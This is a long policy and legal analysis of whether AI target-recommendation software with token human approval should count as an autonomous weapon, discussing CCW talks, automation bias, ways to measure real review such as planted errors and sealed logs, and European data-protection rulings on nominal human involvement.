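The limits on scale go furthest beyond what current law requires. Proportionality and precautions apply to each attack, however many a force carries out, and no rule caps the number of strikes per day. A limit on the number of engagements would address operational tempo directly. But the text lists such a limit only as one way to control a weapon's effects, so a government could set a high number or choose a different kind of limit.

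Legal review could bring the most immediate practical change. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Software that only advises may escape review if a state does not regard it as any of these. EJIL: Talk! points out that the broad September 2026 wording might extend review to equipment that is not itself a weapon, though it is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

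Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the final report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But it says Russia, the United States and others weakened the text before its adoption, and that it lost its references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those cuts matter for recommendation software because an officer can hardly assess a label if nobody can trace its source. The wording on legal reviews, however, had been strengthened to "must" by the last day of the talks, though Turkey read this, like the rest of the text, as adding no new obligation.

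### Automation bias without a human?

The clause asks states to mitigate automation bias in weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Since the bias requires a person who relies on the machine, this makes sense only if someone is involved at another point. A commander may trust the weapon too much when deciding where to release it, or a supervisor may watch it attack the wrong vehicle and assume that its choice is correct. The December text also provides for ways to deactivate the weapon, but these are of little use if the person who can do so never doubts it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots describes automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control.

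Because the September wording emphasizes capability, it also covers the case of a crew that approves every shot from a weapon that could fire without them. That crew is exposed to automation bias in the same way as an officer reviewing recommendations.

Treating nominally approved strikes as autonomous would create a circular rule. Suppose an approval counts as intervention only if it is effective, the stricter of the two readings discussed earlier. A force whose officers defer to the software would then have an autonomous weapon system and a duty to reduce the officers' automation bias. If it succeeded, the approvals would become effective, the system would no longer count as autonomous, and the duty would lapse. The force could then drop the training and extra reviewers that had made the approvals effective. Applying the duty to every target-recommendation system, however well its reviewers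 performed, would avoid this.

### Would the label add protection or dilute it?

Supporters of new rules argue that existing law was written for human decisions. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons that go beyond existing humanitarian law. One of its examples is a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. An autonomous weapon may strike the bus after it has become civilian again, so the ICRC would limit such weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A recommendation based on old data can lead to the same error if the approver doesn't check what the bus is doing now. However, the ICRC does not propose to classify recommendation software as an autonomous weapon.

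Classifying such strikes as autonomous would also shift attention from the officer to the institution. Existing law forbids an officer to approve a target without feasible checks, but it leaves forces wide discretion over staffing, interface design and pace. Limits on scale and measures against automation bias would apply before anyone decided on a particular strike. Stop Killer Robots (2026) adds that responsibility and accountability are meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. Coco's results partly support this, since an operator who cannot recognise an error is hard to convict.

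Russia sees no need for additional restrictions. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate told a preparatory meeting after the September talks that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons using AI and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The first point has some force, even for those who don't share Russia's interest in keeping its options open. Officers who approve targets without feasible checks already break the law, and a force that ignores the duty to verify may also ignore a duty to mitigate automation bias. But this is more a reason to expect little from new rules than a reason to reject them. The duty to verify does not specify how many targets one reviewer may handle, and a more specific rule would at least make some breaches easier to identify.

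Another objection, which Bo and Dorsey share, is that widening the Geneva group's remit could set back the rules for autonomous weapons. Many more armed forces use decision-support software than weapons that choose their own targets, so a broader definition would give more governments a reason to resist strict duties. The duties might also become vaguer to cover both a drone that attacks by itself and a program that ranks a list, since a requirement such as a self-destruct mechanism makes little sense for a database.

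Classifying these strikes as autonomous could also weaken the incentive to keep a human approver. If the classification is the same whether an officer approves each target hurriedly or nobody approves it, a force has less legal reason to keep the officer, who might still catch some mistakes. A definition that treated carefully approved strikes differently would preserve part of the incentive, but only if states could tell careful approval from careless approval.

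States could instead regulate recommendation software without calling it an autonomous weapon. SIPRI reports an argument that such software already falls within the group's mandate, which covers "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". A separate section could require training, time for verification and access to sources, while leaving out the rules on self-destruction. This would avoid much of the dilution problem, but governments that rely on the software would still have reasons to object.

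### After the Review Conference

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented consensus, according to the legal news service JURIST. States gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, with work to take place in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome, while Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward".

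## Can such a test be applied to a real system?

An assessor with complete records could apply an actual-role test to the extreme cases but would struggle with many in between. The approval rate is the easiest figure to produce, but it would not help much. The test also works better when applied to the software's conditions of use than to the software itself.

Several objections to the test would remain even if the assessor worked inside the force and could see every log, order, video and later investigation.

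### One system, several categories

A headquarters might run the same recommendation software around the clock. In the morning, one officer reviews ten fixed targets, with half an hour and all the sources for each. In the evening, another officer gets 90 recommendations in two hours and sees only labels and scores. If only effective approval counts as human intervention, the software might be a decision-support system in the morning and an autonomous system in the evening, and a legal category that changes between shifts seems unworkable.

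American practice already accepts some changes of this kind. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the US military's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the expert group in Geneva, gives the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The same missile is semi-autonomous if the operator identifies a particular tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find tanks itself.

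However, the missile's category depends on one fact, which the operator knows before firing. An assessor can only estimate how well an officer checks recommendations, and needs many decisions to do so. Suppose that a rule classifies the system as autonomous when officers catch fewer than half of the wrong recommendations, and that one officer has a steady 55% chance of catching each. With nine wrong recommendations per session, this officer would fall below half by chance in about 38% of sessions. Even over 100 wrong recommendations, the officer would fall below half about 13% of the time. An assessor could therefore classify a unit from a month of its decisions more reliably than an officer from one evening's.

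*The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a working paper the United States submitted in 2025, uses a more stable criterion. As Sari quotes it, an autonomous weapon system can, once activated, "initiate and execute all actions necessary to engage the target" without its operator. Engineers can determine from the design whether a system meets this criterion, and the answer does not change from shift to shift. But the criterion is stable because it leaves out how carefully anyone checks the target, which is the point in dispute.

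Even the American paper takes some account of operators' intentions. It would exclude missiles that lock on to a target after launch, because operators generally expect them to find the intended target. Sari adds that such a missile starts to resemble a weapon that selects its own targets if the operator widens the search to let it attack any member of a class. The American line therefore also has a grey area, though a smaller one than a test of attention would have.

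### What a legal review can see

Lawyers review a new weapon before a force uses it. They can examine the screen, the test results and the manual, but they cannot observe how officers will behave six months into a war, at the end of a night shift, after approving hundreds of the system's recommendations.

*Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), by the organisation Article 36, proposes a partial solution. Weapon reviewers would consider the operational structures around a technology as well as the technology itself, and would conduct a new review whenever the configuration or software changed significantly. For example, if a force reconfigured an armed drone that people control directly so that it took targeting instructions from a separate computer, lawyers would have to review the drone and the computer together, even if each had passed before. Article 36 does not think national reviews are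 enough by themselves, and also wants a legal obligation to ensure human control.

This proposal deals better with changes to equipment than to staffing. If a commander halves the number of reviewers or doubles the number of targets, the software stays the same and nothing obviously triggers a new review. Lawyers could close some of this gap by approving the software only for a stated workload. A force that exceeded the workload would then be using an unreviewed configuration.

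Some human judgement also takes place before deployment, when a review can examine it. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that American policy should define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Reviewers could then also examine who chose the target categories and who tested the model, but they still would not know whether an officer will later look at the video of a particular vehicle. Checking that was thorough in trials may also become less thorough in use, because people tend to rely more on a machine that keeps being right.

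### How much attention is enough?

No obvious principle makes 80 seconds too short but 90 seconds long enough, and opponents and supporters of new rules largely agree on this. In a 2024 submission on autonomous weapons, the United States wrote that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context. Article 36 concedes that its framework does not show clearly where human control becomes insufficient, and offers reviewers a set of questions instead.

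The law of armed conflict already relies on standards that judges can apply without specifying a percentage. NATO doctrine, as Sari quotes it, requires "reasonable certainty" that a target is a valid military objective before a force engages it. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, appeal judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that an object was contributing to military action.

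A vague standard can also give clear answers at the extremes. The United States says in its submission that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon system's recommendations exercises little, if any, judgement over the use of force. It therefore accepts the central observation behind the argument for de facto autonomy, but it treats such an approval as a failure of judgement and does not propose reclassifying the system.

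The choice between these two approaches affects how much vagueness is tolerable. A court can decide after a strike whether an officer's checks were reasonable, but a category that imposes duties, such as limits on the number of engagements, has to be clear beforehand so that the force knows which duties apply. Lawmakers could choose a number, as they do for speed limits. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour can be sensible if crashes become much deadlier above it, even though nothing special happens at exactly 50.

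Trials could provide similar evidence for review time. Suppose officers catch 20% of wrong recommendations when they have one minute to review each, 50% with five minutes, 60% with ten and 62% with 20. Ten minutes would then be a defensible minimum, since another ten would add little. These figures are invented. Real ones would surely differ between a vehicle in a field and a house in a city, so a single minimum for all targets would be a poor rule.

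Negotiators have also tried to describe the standard by the officer's attitude. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, writes that in March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations objected that this was too weak to protect civilians. Good faith would also fail as a test of an officer's real role because it would not identify automation bias: someone who honestly trusts a wrong label is acting in good faith. Requiring "care" could make the test stricter, but the proposed wording leaves open how much care is enough.

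### When deference is reasonable

An officer who defers to a very accurate machine may be making the best use of the available evidence. Suppose that 990 of the machine's 1,000 recommendations are right, and that an officer who judges each target independently is right 90% of the time. The officer will disagree with 99 of the correct recommendations and nine of the 10 wrong ones, so when the two disagree, the officer is right only once in 12 times.

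If the officer rejected every disputed target, the force would avoid nine mistaken strikes and lose 99 genuine targets. Deferring to the machine every time would therefore produce the most correct decisions, but losing 11 genuine targets to prevent one mistaken strike could still be acceptable, because a mistaken strike can kill a family and a lost target may be available again tomorrow. Better still, the officer could use their own judgement as a signal of where to check, and take a longer look at only the 108 disputed targets.

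In its 2024 submission, the United States quotes draft articles, written with several allies, that require reliance on a machine to be in good faith and consistent with due diligence. Whether reliance is lawful may depend on how well the machine is likely to perform its function, what alternatives customary military practice offers, and how urgent the situation is. On these factors, relying on automatic defences against an incoming missile is much easier to justify than relying on a label to strike a fixed building.

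The expected performance also has to be specific to the conditions at hand. In the example, the software could be wrong about six of 20 vehicles under trees and four of the other 980 targets. It would then be 99% accurate overall but only 70% accurate under trees, and an officer would be mistaken to rely on the overall figure there. Sari makes the related legal point that the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object in the picture is a launcher and not a lorry.

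If such officers have good reasons to defer to the machine, that is a strong objection to calling them careless. It is a weaker objection to calling the arrangement autonomous, because the machine can still determine which targets the force strikes. The United States maintains that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful. On that view, calling an arrangement autonomous describes who or what selects the targets and does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

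### Approving a human analyst's work

Senior officers have always approved targets they did not investigate themselves. Minimal checking by the approver therefore cannot be enough to make a strike autonomous, because many strikes planned entirely by people would then count as autonomous.

In the deliberate targeting process that Sari describes, the final approver may spend a minute on a target because other people have already spent days on it. Analysts locate a candidate, describe it and assess its importance. Others check whether the intelligence is accurate and current. The target then undergoes formal validation to establish whether it is lawful and fits the rules of engagement, and the crew must positively identify it before firing.

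An actual-role test can allow for this if it covers the whole chain, not only the final approver. A commander who approves an analyst's careful nomination without reading it is careless, but a person still selected the target. If software identified the target and nobody examined it before the commander approved it, no person selected it.

The chain is harder to assess when an analyst uses software too. An analyst who glances at a label and forwards it adds little beyond a name on the record, so the assessor has to examine the analyst's checking as well as the commander's. Sari observes that automated tools sometimes inform decisions that remain open in substance, and sometimes reduce the operator's role to confirming the output. He defines decision-support software as software with at least one layer of human decision-making, however thin, between its output and the use of force. This definition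 is easy to apply, but it does not distinguish an analyst who investigates from one who only forwards labels.

An assessor could also use human work as a baseline, by putting the same mistakes into nominations from analysts and from software and comparing how many the approvers catch. If they catch 30% in both cases, the software has not made them less attentive. The force may still be worse off if the software has replaced analysts who used to remove errors earlier, or if it repeats one mistake across hundreds of similar scenes, which a group of analysts would be less likely to do.

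According to a chair's summary that Sari quotes, some delegations in Geneva had a similar worry and wanted a narrow characterisation that would not prohibit or regulate weapons that forces already use lawfully. Others wanted a broad one to avoid loopholes, such as the token human approval discussed earlier.

### Why approval rates cannot serve as the test

An approval rate is cheap to calculate and difficult to dispute, so a regulator might be tempted to use it. But, as the earlier comparison of a careful and an inattentive officer showed, it does not reveal how many mistakes people catch. If reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, the relationship is:

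approval rate = 1 − (share of recommendations that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers catch)

In each row below, reviewers consider 1,000 recommendations and reject 20. The last column gives the number of mistakes an assessor would expect to find by thoroughly investigating 200 approved targets chosen at random.

| Wrong recommendations | Share caught | Approval rate | Errors that pass | Expected errors in a sample of 200 |
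|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 100% | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| 40 (4%) | 50% | 98% | 20 | 4 |
| 100 (10%) | 20% | 98% | 80 | 16 |
| 200 (20%) | 10% | 98% | 180 | 37 |

The sample would distinguish the first force from the third, although their approval rates are identical. But investigating 200 targets is much more work than counting approvals, and a strike may destroy the evidence investigators need.

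A legal limit on approval rates would also be easy to evade. Suppose a rule classified any system with an approval rate above 95% as autonomous. The force in the third row could comply by rejecting another 30 recommendations at random. This would stop only two or three of its 80 errors and lose 27 or 28 genuine targets. To comply, the force in the first row, whose reviewers make no mistakes, would have to reject genuine targets or use less accurate software.

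### Better measures of real checking

An assessor can learn more by inserting recommendations that are known to be wrong into the ordinary queue and recording how many the officers reject. Of the available measures, this comes closest to testing the claim behind de facto autonomy, that officers would have approved a recommendation even if it had been wrong. The assessor also needs to know how many correct recommendations the officers reject, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

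Planted errors accumulate slowly. If one recommendation in 50 is a planted error, an officer who reviews 90 recommendations per session needs about 28 sessions to see 50 planted errors. If the officer catches 30 of them, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 72%. Twenty officers would together see 50 planted errors in less than two sessions, but their combined rate could hide one officer who catches none.

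The planted errors also have to resemble the software's real mistakes. Almost any officer would notice a bus labelled "tank", but real mistakes may involve a misleading image or an old database entry, which are harder to imitate. Planting too many errors would distort the result, because people look harder for something they expect to find. Officers might also learn to recognise the planted errors, and the force would need a reliable way to stop one from leading to a real strike. Even a well-designed planted error tests only whether officers catch that kind of mistake. A mislabelled ambulance, for example, does not test whether an officer would notice a family that the software failed to detect, or would judge the expected civilian harm correctly.

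Review time is easier to collect, but an assessor must compare it with the difficulty of the task. If a decision depends on a three-minute video and the officer approved after 40 seconds, the officer cannot have watched it all at normal speed. Identical times for an isolated launcher and a crowded apartment block would also be suspicious. But long reviews do not prove careful checking, because an officer may have left the screen open while doing something else. A short review may also be adequate if the officer is experienced or already knows the site. The assessor should not use the software's confidence score to measure difficulty, because the software's most confident mistakes would then count as easy cases that needed little time.

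Logs of which sources officers opened can reveal that an officer checked nothing. If an officer approved 90 targets without opening a single video, image or intercept, and nobody else briefed the officer on them, the officer had little basis for disagreeing with the software. Opening a file is weak evidence of reading it, though, and officers rewarded for opening files would open more of them whether or not they read them. The logs would also miss a phone call to the analyst who watched the drone video. A source can also contain the same error as the recommendation. An officer who read the ten-year-old entry for the school in Minab would not have discovered the school without also noticing the entry's date.

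Rejections show that an officer can distinguish good recommendations from bad ones if they later prove right more often than chance would predict. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, an officer who rejects at random will be right about 10% of the time. An officer whose rejections are right 80% of the time is doing better than chance, so the approval step has some effect on which targets the force strikes. But an officer who rejects only five recommendations, all of them wrong, has a perfect record on this measure even after approving 95 other wrong ones. Forces also have less reason to investigate a target they did not strike, so they may seldom learn whether a rejection was right.

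For the evening officer, the logs would show 80 seconds per target and no sources opened, and the unit might catch almost none of the errors planted over a month. An assessor could then say with some confidence that the software's output was determining the strikes. The morning officer's unit might open most sources, take longer over difficult targets and catch 80% of the planted errors, which would support the opposite conclusion. If a unit opened half the sources and caught 40% of the planted errors, the assessment would remain in dispute until someone chose a threshold, even with complete records.

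### Classifying the conditions of use

Regulators could avoid some of these problems by classifying the conditions in which people use the software. Article 36's discussion paper allows for this, because it distinguishes systems that do not permit sufficient human control from those "operating without" it. Software that permits careful review could then be acceptable in one operation and unacceptable in another.

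*Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), another American statement in Geneva, also divides the subject by use, into three scenarios: using autonomous functions to strike an intended target more accurately, using technology to inform decisions, and using weapons that select targets no operator specifically intended to strike. It then raises the question of when a decision-maker may lawfully rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective. Conditions of use could help answer that question for each type of target.

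For example, a force might set the following conditions, with figures based on trials using planted errors. The ones here are invented.

| Condition | Fixed building | Rocket launcher in open ground |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Sources the reviewer must have | Recent images, date of the database entry, video of who uses the building | Live video |
| Independent reviewers | 2 | 1 |
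| Planted errors caught in trials | At least 80% | At least 70% |

The conditions would depend on one another. Article 36 suggests that an autonomous weapon system with broad target profiles may need tighter limits on where and how long it operates. A force that wanted to review buildings faster might likewise have to add reviewers or restrict the software to sites with recent images.

The conditions could also specify tasks that a person must perform. Sari considers the quality control of intelligence harder to automate than finding or matching targets, because judging a source's credibility usually depends on qualitative assessment. A force could therefore require an analyst to check the reliability and age of the information before a recommendation reaches the approver. The requirement would apply to recommendations from both people and software.

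A commander would know in advance whether an operation met the conditions, so its category would not depend on how alert an officer was at the time. Lawyers could review the conditions before deployment, and an order to exceed them would leave a record. If the force broke the conditions, the stricter duties for autonomous weapons could apply to that operation, or a higher commander could be required to authorise it.

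But conditions of use guarantee only the opportunity to check, which an officer may not take. Officers may also check less well in wartime than in trials, so the force would need to keep planting errors during operations and revise the conditions if officers caught a smaller share of them. It would need a narrow definition of urgency, so that commanders could not exempt every target by calling it urgent.

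## Could anyone outside the military verify it?

A military can set conditions for its own software and test its own officers, but outsiders would have to trust its account of the results. They cannot see how carefully an officer reviewed a target, and the best-developed proposal for tamper-evident records would solve only part of the problem. European data protection law offers a partial precedent. Courts and regulators there have found human review to be nominal without measuring anyone's attention, mostly by requiring organisations to show that the review was real.

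### Why inspectors can count tanks but not reviews

Arms control in Europe has traditionally dealt with objects. Under the now defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Vienna Document, which is still valid, states exchanged photographs of their weapon types and gave the gun calibre and unladen weight of their tanks. Inspectors could then visit bases and observe manoeuvres. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) explains that a total ban on armed drones could work the same way, because bomb bays, guns and missile mountings are visible from outside.

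But around 40 countries already own armed drones, and he doubts they will give them up soon. A ban on autonomous attack alone would give inspectors no physical difference to check, since the same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, depending on its software. Armed forces would regard an inspection of that software as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one, they could upload a different version after the inspectors left.

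Target-recommendation systems are even harder to inspect. The software can run on ordinary computers in a headquarters, with no weapon attached. Even a complete copy of the program would not show which category it belongs to under an actual-role test, because officers can use the same program carefully on one shift and carelessly on the next. An inspector would need to know how many reviewers were on duty, which sources they could open, what their orders were and what they did. That information is in secret records that the force itself writes. If the system required officers to tick a box confirming that they had examined the sources, the records would show a thorough review of every target, whether or not one took place.

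Outsiders can sometimes infer a lack of human control from a system's behaviour. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than any plausible number of operators could direct. These signs are less useful for recommendation software because outsiders cannot tell from a high tempo how long each review took, as the first day of strikes on Iran showed.

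### Sealing the record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking whether a person controlled an attack after it had happened, instead of trying to prove beforehand that a weapon could not attack alone. Altmann's later article develops the scheme, which works as follows:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, the identities of the operator and commander, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
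2. A device called a "glass box", because its design is public, computes a hash of this record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it. The box stores the hash with the time of the command.
3. A second glass box on the weapon records the time of firing and receives the console's code over the communications link. The command must come before the shot.
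4. An international organisation set up by the treaty collects the codes, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, the organisation chooses some attacks, either at random or because another party has raised doubts, and asks for the original records. If a record produces the same hash as before, nobody has altered it since the attack.

The scheme takes account of military secrecy. Someone who stole the database of codes would learn nothing useful from it, and the state would hand over a record only once the information no longer affected the fighting, probably within about a year. Random selection would also keep the number of disclosures small. Suppose a force carried out 1,000 strikes and officers approved 50 of them after a five-second glance. Inspectors who opened 20 records at random would have a nearly 65% chance of finding at least one of the 50. With 60 records, the chance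 would be about 96%.

Altmann thinks the cost would be negligible, because armed forces already routinely record remote-controlled attacks, and that the main problem is a lack of political will. He may be underestimating the secrecy problem, since a year-old record can still reveal how well a sensor performs or who supplied a piece of intelligence. He acknowledges that the scheme needs development and testing, and that researchers have yet to study systematically how a state might cheat. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he quotes, judged arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for technical means to change that.

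### What a sealed log could prove

The scheme is for remotely operated weapons, where one person at a console selects the target and fires. With a target-recommendation system, an officer at a desk may approve a strike hours before an aircraft crew carries it out. A log of the crew's commands would correctly show that a human released the weapon, but not how anyone chose the target. To cover that step, the force would also have to seal a record of the officer's session and link it to the strike. The record would need to include the recommendation, the sources available, the sources the officer opened and the time the officer took.

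The table assumes that a force has done all this.

| Question | Could the sealed log answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did anyone alter the record after the strike? | Yes |
| Did an approval come before the strike? | Yes, if the two records are linked |
| Who approved it? | Partly; it shows whose key unlocked the system |
| How long was the recommendation open, and what was on the screen? | Yes |
| Did the officer read and think about it? | No |
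| Would the officer have rejected a wrong recommendation? | Not from one approval |
| Was the record honest when the force sealed it? | No; a staged review would also produce a valid hash |

Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command. They propose making the evidence hard to forge, for example by requiring a physical key that the operator must keep under personal control. But officers can lend their keys, and video of an operator's hands does not show what the operator is thinking.

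A log is therefore much better at exposing a nominal review than at confirming a real one. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) includes an early version of the organisation's fire-button example, in which a person with no other information presses the button every time a light comes on. A log that preserved the contents of the screen would expose this. If the force added a video feed that the person never watched, the log would look much better even though the person behaved the same way.

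Gubrud and Altmann would also require the information on the screen to let the commander tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". A system that showed its users only conclusions would fail this standard, and inspectors could check this from the log without knowing the officer's state of mind.

### Who would open the records?

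An international inspectorate would need a treaty, but a government could appoint national inspectors without one. Inspectors with security clearance could read intelligence that no state would show to foreigners. They could also interview officers, visit a night shift unannounced and run the planted-error tests described earlier. If they worked outside the chain of command that ordered the strikes, they would have less reason to excuse what they found. Still, they would answer to the same government, which could keep their reports secret. Their approval might reassure a parliament, but an enemy would be unlikely to trust it.

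Blanchard and Goussac (2025) recount in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a UN special rapporteur recommended transparency in the legal reviews of robotic weapons in 2013. Publishing a review would show what the lawyers approved, but not how officers later used the weapon.

A parliamentary committee or a court could investigate after a strike, where national law lets it demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Investigators can ask about things that no log contains, such as what the officer understood the label to mean or whether a superior had complained about rejections. But an inquiry usually starts with a strike that has visibly gone wrong, whereas random audits would also examine ordinary approvals, including those in which the software happened to be right and nobody had checked. The public learns an inquiry's findings only if someone publishes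 them, and the Pentagon had not published its findings nine months after the strike on the school in Minab.

Sealed logs would help any of these investigations, because an investigator would know that nobody had rewritten the file after learning who died. A force could start keeping them before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests states could use them as a confidence-building measure, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes.

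### How European law tests for a token human

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organisations from fully automating decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing an online loan application. The law allows exceptions, for example when the person gives explicit consent.

An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every result. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, quotes European guidelines that rule this out. Under them, an organisation cannot escape the article "by fabricating human involvement", and any oversight must be more than "a token gesture". This test of the human's actual role already applies to banks, employers and public bodies.

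#### The credit score that settled the loan

SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on a finding by the German court that had referred the case, which was that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of this factual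 finding.

This resembles relying on an approval rate, which cannot distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. Diligent staff who concluded that low scores were nearly always justified could have produced the same pattern. The judges did not need to make that distinction, because they asked how much the score determined the outcome, not how bank staff reviewed applications. The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacked the information.

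A similar rule for targeting would treat the recommendation as the decision whenever approvers nearly always followed it. Nobody would have to prove what an officer was thinking, and the duties would fall on whoever built or ran the software. But the rule would also cover a very accurate system whose reviewers checked every target and rightly agreed.

#### The reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on token review in April 2023, in a case about Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. In the original case, Uber said that an "Operational Risk team" took these decisions (EU Law Analysis, 2021), and it won on that point. The appeal judges overturned that result because they found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

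According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud. But nobody had spoken to the drivers, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a blocked driver and talked to them before deciding.

Uber held the records, and it lost because it failed to show that its staff had genuinely reviewed the drivers' files. The drivers did not have to prove that nobody had looked at them, and the ruling does not establish that every reviewer was careless. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court also refused to let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply.

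In August 2026 the Dutch regulator imposed a much larger fine, €824.99 million, on Uber for automatically deactivating drivers suspected of fraud or with low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber is appealing, and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, so even a regulator with legal powers over the company took about six years to issue the fine.

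#### Recruiters who thought they were deciding

Since February 2026, British data protection law has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that the decisions were solely automated.

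In one of the ICO's case studies, recruitment software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but looks mainly at the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. The same recruitment process can therefore contain both human and automated decisions, depending on whether the manager read about the candidate.

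The ICO also found that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. It does not accept that the people who configured the software supply the missing human involvement, because they did their work long before anyone applied and could not change a particular outcome. That reasoning counts against the idea, raised earlier about American policy, that judgement at the design stage can make up for a nominal approval.

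Regulators mostly look for working conditions and records, since they cannot observe attention either. The Dutch draft includes questions about whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and whether they can correct or disregard its data. The ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, calls for manageable caseloads, enough time, and a log of each override and the reasons for it. Frequent agreement with the software is a warning sign of inadequate review, but not proof. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO's early view was that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output.

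### What carries over to targeting

The way civilian regulation assigns the burden of proof could carry over best to military targeting. A force that says its officers review every target has the logs, staffing records and orders, while the people hit by a strike have none of them. A treaty or national law could require the force to produce evidence of real review, and treat a strike as approved in name only if it could not. That evidence could include what civilian regulators already request, such as caseloads, the sources reviewers could consult and examples of recommendations they rejected for good reasons.

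The law can set such a standard even for secret work. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) mentions similar British provisions for law enforcement and the intelligence services. Enforcing such a standard against an army at war would be harder.

The Dutch courts could order Uber to disclose information and make it pay when it did not comply, but no international body has comparable power over a state that keeps its targeting records secret. An inspectorate could announce that the state had refused a request, and other governments could judge the refusal for themselves, but a state with something to hide might prefer that to releasing the records.

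Uber's drivers knew when they had lost their accounts, and many of them could combine their complaints. The family of a person killed in a strike may never learn that software recommended the target, and even if they suspect it, they may have no court that will hear them. The complaint that led to the 2026 fine depended on a human rights organisation gathering scattered cases. Groups that monitor airstrikes could do some of this work, but they would lack a driver's right to ask for the data.

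Public disclosure could help an enemy kill military personnel, a danger that employers do not usually face when they disclose information. An enemy who learned which signs raise a confidence score could avoid showing them, or could arrange for civilians to show them. Releasing records months later reduces this danger but does not remove it if the force is still using the same model. National inspectors are a more realistic option than public disclosure because they can see current settings without publishing them.

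The recruitment findings also don't apply directly to targeting. Managers paid least attention to low-scoring candidates, who were the people harmed by the decision. In targeting, the harm falls on people near the top of the list, where an officer is more likely to look. The same pattern of neglect is therefore less likely, but an officer can look at an entry without checking it. A rejected applicant may also be able to have the decision reconsidered, whereas a review after a strike can only establish what went wrong.

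### Rules that bind without inspection

States accept many rules of war that have no system of outside verification. Gubrud and Altmann write that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, although these bans lack compliance measures. On this view, the difficulty of inspecting a headquarters is no reason to leave nominal approval unregulated.

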